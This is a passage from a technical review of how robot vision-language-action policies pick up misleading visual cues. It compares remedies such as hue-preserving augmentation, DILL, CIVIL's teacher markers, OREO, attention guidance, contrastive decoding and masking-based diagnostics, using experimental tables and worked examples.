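Among the three copies, choosing the block that looks red is right in one and wrong in another. A network could in principle work out the shift from the colour of the table and undo it, but that is much harder to learn than recognising red. If the red block was usually on the left, going left would now be the easier rule to learn. A 10° shift would have done no harm, because red would still look red. A program could also rewrite the instruction to name the new colour, as ROSIE does when it changes an object.

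In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied whether a coloured spotlight could make VLAs fail. In LIBERO's grocery tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 89.4% of trials under ordinary light, 7.8% under random spotlights and none under a spotlight chosen to do the most harm. After they trained it with hue shifts of up to 180° in either direction and large changes in saturation and brightness, success under the harmful spotlight rose to 93.2%.

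With grey images, the policy trained with augmentation still succeeded in 90.5% of trials, compared with 10.0% for the policy trained without it, so it could do the grocery tasks without colour. The result doesn't show any harm from ignoring colour, because the groceries also differ in shape and position.

The harm appeared when a real robot arm had to choose between a red ball and a blue ball of the same shape. The 240 demonstrations covered every arrangement of the two balls over four starting positions, so the correct ball could not be predicted from position. Each success rate below comes from 80 trials.

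| SmolVLA training | Success, ordinary light (%) | Failures from grasping the wrong ball, ordinary light (%) | Success, spotlight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 78.8 | 11.8 | 21.3 |
| All colour properties varied | 48.8 | 90.2 | 37.5 |
| Hue kept fixed | 95.0 | 0 | 88.8 |

Under ordinary light, the policy trained with hue shifts picked the correct ball and finished the task in 39 trials and grasped the wrong ball in 37, about what random choice would produce. It could still grasp a ball but could no longer identify the one the user wanted.

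Watanabe and colleagues corrected this by leaving hue unchanged while still widely varying saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. With narrower ranges, success under the spotlight was only 45.0%. The method also did best when the robot had to tell red from pink, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness, although all its spotlight failures in that task came from grasping the wrong object.

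The π0.5 results support the remedy less clearly. Without augmentation, π0.5 succeeded in 38 of 80 trials under ordinary light and grasped the wrong ball in 35, so it was already choosing roughly at random. With hue kept fixed, it succeeded in 41 and grasped the wrong ball in the other 39. The researchers suspect its pretraining is responsible. Preserving the colour information in the images does not help if the policy never learned to use it.

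### Unfamiliar scene or misleading cue?

A robot that fails on a new tablecloth was not necessarily using the old one as a cue. If the cloth was plain in every demonstration, the policy could not have learned to choose the task by it. The policy might still fail on a striped cloth through ordinary visual fragility, because it never learned to find a can against stripes. But if the cloth was striped whenever the robot had to fetch a can and plain whenever it had to fetch a cup, the policy may have learned to choose the task by the cloth.

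Swapping the familiar pairings, as Xing and colleagues did with camera angles, distinguishes between these explanations. Suppose the can and the cup are both on the plain cloth, which went with the cup in training. A robot that is asked for the can but fetches the cup is relying on the cloth, while one that fumbles and fetches neither shows no sign of doing so. A completely new cloth would not reveal the difference, because no task goes with it.

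Xie and colleagues tested the policy with new textures and reported success rates. These rates measure how much each change hurts performance, but they don't show whether the policy relied on a misleading cue.

### Separating the task from its appearance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. Their method, DILL, uses augmented video to teach a policy which differences between scenes to ignore.

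They first train two networks on short clips from robot recordings. The task encoder learns to give similar lists of numbers to two copies of the same clip with different viewpoints, backgrounds, lighting or image noise. The domain encoder does the opposite, giving similar lists to different clips that share the same alteration. Both use a contrastive loss:

loss = −log [exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(z, z_k)/τ)]

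Here s measures how similar two lists are, z and z⁺ are the lists that should match, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar lists. The sum covers z⁺ and the lists from other examples. The loss is small when z is much closer to z⁺ than to the others. A further penalty discourages overlap between the information in the task and domain lists.

The researchers then freeze both encoders and train the robot policy. The policy uses the current image and the instruction to predict the task encoder's list for the next few moments. It also forms a description of the present, which is trained to be unrelated to the domain encoder's list. The policy computes its action from the prediction and the description.

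Kim and colleagues tested for fragility using the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus. All the policies in the comparison received only the view from a fixed external camera.

| Success rate (%) | Original LIBERO | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Average of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
| Plain cloning with augmented data | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
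| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

DILL averaged 11.4 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest of the earlier models. This lead came from camera changes and image noise, while OpenVLA-OFT did better with new lighting and backgrounds. DILL succeeded in only 2.9% of trials with reworded instructions, compared with 70.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. Across all seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, Kim and colleagues report success rates of 50.8% for DILL and 55.8% for OpenVLA-OFT.

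They repeated Xing and colleagues' LIBERO test with swapped camera views to check whether the policies relied on a cue. They also tried a view midway between left and right that no policy had been trained on.

| Percentage of trials | Success, familiar pairings | Success, midway view | Success, swapped views | Did a task that went with the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 68 | 22 | 0 | 73 |
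| Plain cloning with augmented data | 82 | 10 | 2 | 69 |
| DILL without the prediction | 50 | 62 | 62 | 3 |
| DILL | 66 | 62 | 58 | 5 |

Plain cloning did badly from the midway view, which could mean either that it was fragile or that it relied on viewpoint. When the views were swapped, the robot did a task associated with the view in 73% of trials, which shows that it relied on viewpoint in those trials.

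Augmented data alone barely changed this. But the augmented recordings came from other datasets, and the LIBERO recordings still linked each task to its view, so the result doesn't show that augmenting the LIBERO recordings would have failed. When Xing and colleagues added synthetic viewpoints to the recordings that contained the misleading link, their robot relied on the viewpoint much less.

DILL removed the shortcut even without its prediction of the future. That version did slightly better than full DILL on swapped views, though worse on familiar pairings of view and task. In 65% of trials, a version that predicted ordinary video features, without separating task from appearance, still did a task that had been paired with the view in training.

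The pattern was similar on a real arm whose training data showed red targets only from the left and blue targets only from the right. When these pairings were swapped, DILL raised success from 29.7% to 80.2% and cut the share of trials in which the robot went for the wrong target from 47.2% to zero. A version that used the current task list instead of predicting the future one succeeded in 83.3% of trials and also never went for the wrong target. The robot could still tell red from blue, even though some of the task encoder's training clips had altered colours.

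Kim and colleagues caution that the same background pattern can be a misleading cue in one setting and part of the task in another. Training a policy to ignore it everywhere may remove information the robot needs.

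## Marking what matters in the demonstration

Image augmentation requires someone to decide in advance which features of a scene the robot should ignore. The person giving a demonstration usually knows which features matter, but an ordinary recording contains only the movements and the camera images. *CIVIL*, by researchers mostly at Virginia Tech, lets the teacher point out the relevant objects while demonstrating. For example, if the cup always stands next to a bowl, the teacher can put a marker on the cup and say "pick up the cup".

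### Markers and spoken hints

The markers are small printed cubes with patterns that let a camera calculate their position. The teacher attaches them before the demonstrations and removes them afterwards. Software transcribes the teacher's speech, finds the named or marked objects in each image, and blacks out everything else. It also paints over the markers so that the robot does not learn to rely on them.

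Training then has two steps:

1. An encoder network turns each blacked-out image into a short list of numbers, from which the policy learns to predict the teacher's movements. Some of the numbers have to match the marker positions. The others can describe anything else that helps, such as the colour of an indicator light.
2. A second network learns to produce the same numbers from the complete image, because nobody will mark objects when the robot works alone. If f is the encoder, c the second network, y′ the blacked-out image and y the complete one, training minimises ‖f(y′) − c(y)‖².

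In the first step, the policy cannot use the bowl because it is blacked out. But the second step brings back part of the ambiguity. If the bowl is always 10 cm to the right of the cup, the second network can compute the cup's position from the bowl's without error.

Extra scenes with markers and spoken hints but no demonstration, which *CIVIL* calls play data, can prevent this if the cup and the bowl are apart in some of them. The paper treats these scenes as optional but recommends them for a more general purpose, to teach the second network to find the relevant objects in new places.

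### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

*CIVIL* compares its method in simulation with plain cloning and four other ways of learning from images. One of these, BYOL, uses augmentation, learning to describe cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of an image in the same way. In the first task, the robot had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right side of the table in training. After 120 demonstrations, *CIVIL*'s policy nearly always picked up the block when it was in the centre, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the block was on the left or right, *CIVIL*'s policy succeeded in more than 80% of trials and the others in more than 50%.

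This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of knowing which object matters. The method also trained on play scenes in which the objects were arranged randomly, and it was given the block's exact position in each. Some of these scenes may have had the block in the centre. BYOL received the same extra images, but without the positions. The other objects on the table were in random places, so none of them was a misleading cue like the bowl.

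In another simulated task, the robot had to open a drawer if a light bulb was on and move a sliding door if the bulb was off. The method learned this from 40 demonstrations and did significantly better than BYOL. *CIVIL* suggests that BYOL's general-purpose features did not emphasise the bulb. Recolouring may also have contributed to BYOL's weaker result, since the bulb looks yellow when it is on and white when it is off. Plain cloning did surprisingly well.

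The tests on a real arm did include misleading cues:

- When cooking, the robot had to stir vegetables and scoop meat. A tomato can was always in view with the vegetables, and a sauce bottle with the meat.
- When pressing a red button, a yellow cup always stood behind the button.
- When picking up a cup, a bowl always stood in front of it.
- When pulling a bowl to the middle of the table, the bowl always held a plastic aubergine and stood behind a plastic carrot.

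The researchers gave 20 demonstrations of each task, except the button task, which had 10, and broke these pairings in the tests. Their method had a significantly higher success rate in all four tasks than two alternatives that also received information about the relevant objects. One, FiLM, used the spoken instructions. The other, Task-VIOLA, received cut-out images of the relevant objects but still succeeded in fewer than 15% of trials. It also received the complete image, so it could learn from the clutter, and its object detector often failed when the gripper touched something. The researchers did not test plain cloning or augmentation in these four tasks.

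### Five minutes of teaching

Marking objects takes time that a teacher could spend on more demonstrations. To find out whether it is worthwhile, the researchers asked ten university students to teach a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each student had five minutes with markers and speech and five minutes without. Attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds, and the students gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech and 11 without.

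The researchers then pooled the students' recordings and trained each method on about seven minutes of data, or 13 demonstrations with hints and 15 without. The policy trained with hints grasped the cup and brought it to the machine in more than 77% of trials, while plain cloning did so in about 40%. Students rated the markers and speech as intuitive and easy to combine with demonstrating, although eight of the ten had used robots before.

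These results show that the hints were worth the time, but they don't show that the hints corrected a misleading cue. The other objects on the table were placed randomly and the cup always started in the same spot, yet plain cloning failed to pick up the cup in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for the policy trained with hints. *CIVIL* attributes some of this improvement to greater precision, because the marker gives the network the object's exact position.

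### Dropping objects and learning masks

Other methods try to work without the teacher's hints. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) presents OREO, which randomly removes whole objects from a policy's internal description of the image during training. With ordinary dropout, a policy can often still recognise the bowl from the numbers that remain. When OREO removes the whole bowl from a training example, the policy has to find the cup another way.

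The researchers also added OREO to DRIL, an imitation method that rewards a policy for actions that several clones agree on. With OREO, DRIL learned faster in versions of the Atari games Pong and CrazyClimber that contained a misleading cue. DRIL lets the policy practise in the game, but its rewards come from clones, which can also rely on the cue. This evidence comes from four training runs per method in games, not from a physical robot.

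Unlike OREO, a 2025 method tries to identify which objects matter. It adapts de Haan and colleagues' search over input masks to the Action Chunking Transformer, a robot policy that predicts several movements at a time. The method intervenes on the policy's inputs to learn which parts of the observation cause the expert's actions. Unlike the original search, it does not need inputs that each describe one thing, and the paper gives a theoretical justification for dropping this requirement. The paper reports considerably better generalization on a simulated pair of robot arms, but no results from physical ones.

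### Training attention on the right object

Jia, Yang and colleagues, in *GuidedVLA*, use other models to provide the kind of hints that a teacher gave in the coffee task. They work with π0, whose action expert collects information through many attention heads, each of which can focus on a different part of the input. They add three groups of heads with set roles:

- Object heads learn to focus on the object to grasp or the place to put it.
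- Skill heads learn to recognise the current stage of the task, such as picking or placing.
- Depth heads receive information only from a separate network that estimates distances.

The training loss for the object heads is −log m, where m is the share of their attention that falls on the right object. Jia and colleagues measured a share of 8% in π0 before adding the guidance and 84% after, which correspond to losses of about 2.5 and 0.17.

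One model picks out the relevant object and names the skill, another traces the object through the video, and a person checks the resulting labels. Labeling 50 recordings this way takes about 4 minutes, compared with 43.5 minutes by hand, and 92% of recordings need no correction. The robot needs the object and skill labels only during training.

On LIBERO-Plus, the simulated test with changed scenes, the three groups of heads together raised success from 68.2% to 75.4%, and the object heads alone raised it to 73.4%. With reworded instructions, success fell from 63.1% to 62.6%. The researchers also tested six tasks on two physical two-armed robots, with 120 trials per setting.

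| Success on physical robots (%) | Unguided policy | Guided policy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene, object positions varied | 55.8 | 75.8 |
| Distracting objects added | 44.2 | 67.5 |
| Lighting changed | 57.5 | 79.2 |

The guided policy did about 20 points better even in the familiar scene. Adding distracting objects reduced success by 11.6 points without guidance and by 8.3 points with it. Most of the gain therefore comes from better performance across all settings, and only a small part from greater resistance to distraction. None of these settings swapped a cue that had accompanied one task in training, so they do not measure how often the robots took a shortcut.

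### Comparing predictions with and without the object

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, leave the policy as it is and change how the robot chooses its movements. A person or an object detector picks out the target in the first camera image. A tracking program then follows it, and another program paints it out of every later image. The policy predicts an action from both versions of the scene, and the method combines the two predictions:

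p*(a) ∝ p(a | image) × [p(a | image) / p(a | image without the object)]^α

The method further raises the probability of actions that the object's presence made more likely. The setting α controls the size of the increase, and α = 0 gives the ordinary policy.

Suppose a can stands on the right, but a bright window draws the arm to the left because the two went together in training.

| | Go left | Go right |
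|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 60% | 40% |
| Can painted out | 90% | 10% |
| Combined, α = 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Combined, α = 0.2 | 51% | 49% |

In log-odds, the window's influence is unchanged, while the can's is multiplied by 1 + α. With α at 0.2, this is not quite enough to change the decision. Fang and colleagues' guidance uses the same idea but compares predictions with and without the instruction.

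Some policies, such as π0, output a movement instead of a probability for each action, so Wu and colleagues sample 24 movements for each version of the scene and estimate the probabilities from them.

They tested three policies on nine tasks in the SIMPLER simulator. When an automatic detector marked the target, average success rose from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for an older policy called Octo, and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. The averages were no better when a person marked the target. Success fell on some tasks. For example, Octo's success at closing a drawer fell from 31% to 21%.

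Wu and colleagues tested the method on a physical arm, fine-tuning π0 on ten demonstrations of each of six tasks and running 20 trials per task. The method improved success by an average of 108% relative to π0 alone, and the robot took 24% longer. Relative figures can make small gains look large. In cube stacking, success doubled from 5% to 10%, or from one success in 20 trials to two. With the method, performance also suffered less from unfamiliar lighting, table textures, distracting objects and arrangements.

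The method can only strengthen a policy's existing response to the object. If the policy makes the same prediction with and without the object, the ratio in the formula is 1 and the method has no effect. Some of the policies tested on LIBERO-PRO moved the arm toward an object's usual place even when that place was empty.

### Masking as a diagnosis

Hiding parts of an image can also show what a policy relies on. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, calculate an Interventional Significance Score for each small patch of the camera images:

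1. They record the action that the policy predicts from the complete images.
2. They blur a random selection of patches and record the new prediction.
3. They repeat this with 100 random selections.
4. For each patch, they average the squared change in the action over the selections that blurred it.

Suppose there are only three patches, each blurred half the time. Blurring the window shifts the predicted movement 4 cm sideways, blurring the can shifts it 1 cm upwards, and blurring the wall has no effect. The window scores 16 for its own effect plus half of the can's 1, or 16.5. The can scores 1 plus half of the window's 16, or 9, and the wall scores 8.5. The wall scores above zero only because the window and the can were often blurred when it was. The ranking is therefore more informative than the scores.

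The Nuisance Mass Ratio summarises the result for a whole policy. Zhang and colleagues divide each image into the robot, the objects and surfaces the task needs, and everything else, which they call nuisance. They take the highest-scoring 10% of the image and calculate what fraction of it is nuisance. If 40 of the 100 highest-scoring pixels are on the wall, the ratio is 0.4.

To test whether the ratio predicts failure, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones. Success averaged 59% on the familiar tasks, 29% on new tasks that resembled them and 17% on entirely new ones. Across all 41 tasks, the ratio had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so the model usually succeeded less often on tasks where it relied more on nuisance areas.

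This correlation is strong, but it combines familiar and new tasks. New tasks could have both lower success and higher ratios, which would produce a correlation even if the ratio did not predict which of the new tasks would fail. The researchers also chose the 10% cutoff because it gave the strongest correlation of the five cutoffs they tried. The correlation also does not show that the background caused the failures. A policy that does not recognise an unfamiliar object may respond more to the background because it has nothing more useful to respond to.

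The score tracks the policy's behaviour better than attention does. When Zhang and colleagues altered the nuisance areas, changes in the score correlated with changes in the predicted action at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. Calculating the score takes about 5.2 seconds per moment, 66 times as long as an ordinary prediction, so it suits checking recordings but is too slow for monitoring a moving robot.

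Gerigk and colleagues' action margin requires a known cue that engineers can swap. The Nuisance Mass Ratio can reveal reliance on an unsuspected background feature, but someone first has to decide which parts of the image are irrelevant. A simulator can label those parts exactly, but on a real robot another model has to find them, and its mistakes affect the ratio.

### When the light bulb matters

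Many of these methods assume that a person or a helper model knows which objects matter. A simulated task in *CIVIL* shows how this assumption could fail. The robot holds a red block and has to put it on a blue block if a light bulb is on, and on a pink block if the bulb is off. The bulb determines the expert's choice, but a person or model could overlook it because it is in the corner of the scene and the robot never touches it. In the experiment, the expert did name the bulb as relevant.

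Suppose a teacher gives 100 demonstrations, half with the bulb on, and the correct block happens to be on the left in 80 of them. The teacher marks and names only the blocks, so the program blacks out the bulb. A policy could match all 100 demonstrations with the bulb visible, but without it the best remaining rule may be "go left", which matches 80. If the correct block is later on each side equally often, this rule is right only half the time.

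Hiding a real cause has therefore made the robot depend on a spurious cue. The second training step cannot fix this, because it copies a description of the scene that omits the bulb. If more demonstrations with the same hints balanced the two sides, the robot would be less likely to learn the left-hand rule, but it would still have to guess.

The other methods would respond differently to the same mistake:

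- OREO would sometimes drop the bulb, but the policy could still learn to use it from the examples where it was present.
- A search that tries out different masks could discover that the robot does worse without the bulb.
- In Jia and colleagues' method, the object heads would learn to focus on the blocks, but the unguided heads could still use the bulb.
- Wu and colleagues' method would leave the bulb in both versions of the scene. If the program painted out both blocks, the bulb would no longer have a block to direct the arm to, so the comparison might even strengthen its effect.

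The Nuisance Mass Ratio could rank policies wrongly. Zhang and colleagues define nuisance areas as those that do not physically interact with the task, which would seem to include the bulb. A policy that used the bulb correctly would then get a worse ratio than one that ignored it and guessed. The definition would also count a traffic light as a nuisance for a car.

Errors in a helper model can also make a robot perform worse than it would with no guidance. When Jia and colleagues replaced the depth information with noise, success in rearranged scenes was 15.6%, compared with 69.6% for π0 without guidance. They acknowledge that their method depends on factors chosen in advance. *CIVIL* acknowledges that people may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one, and suggests that the robot could remind them. The user study did not test this, and its task had two obvious objects, a cup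 and a coffee machine.

A teacher's list is easier to check than the hidden factors behind a network's output, because the teacher can repeat a demonstration. An engineer could switch the bulb off, leave the blocks where they are, and ask the teacher to do the task again. If the teacher now chooses the pink block, the bulb belongs on the list.
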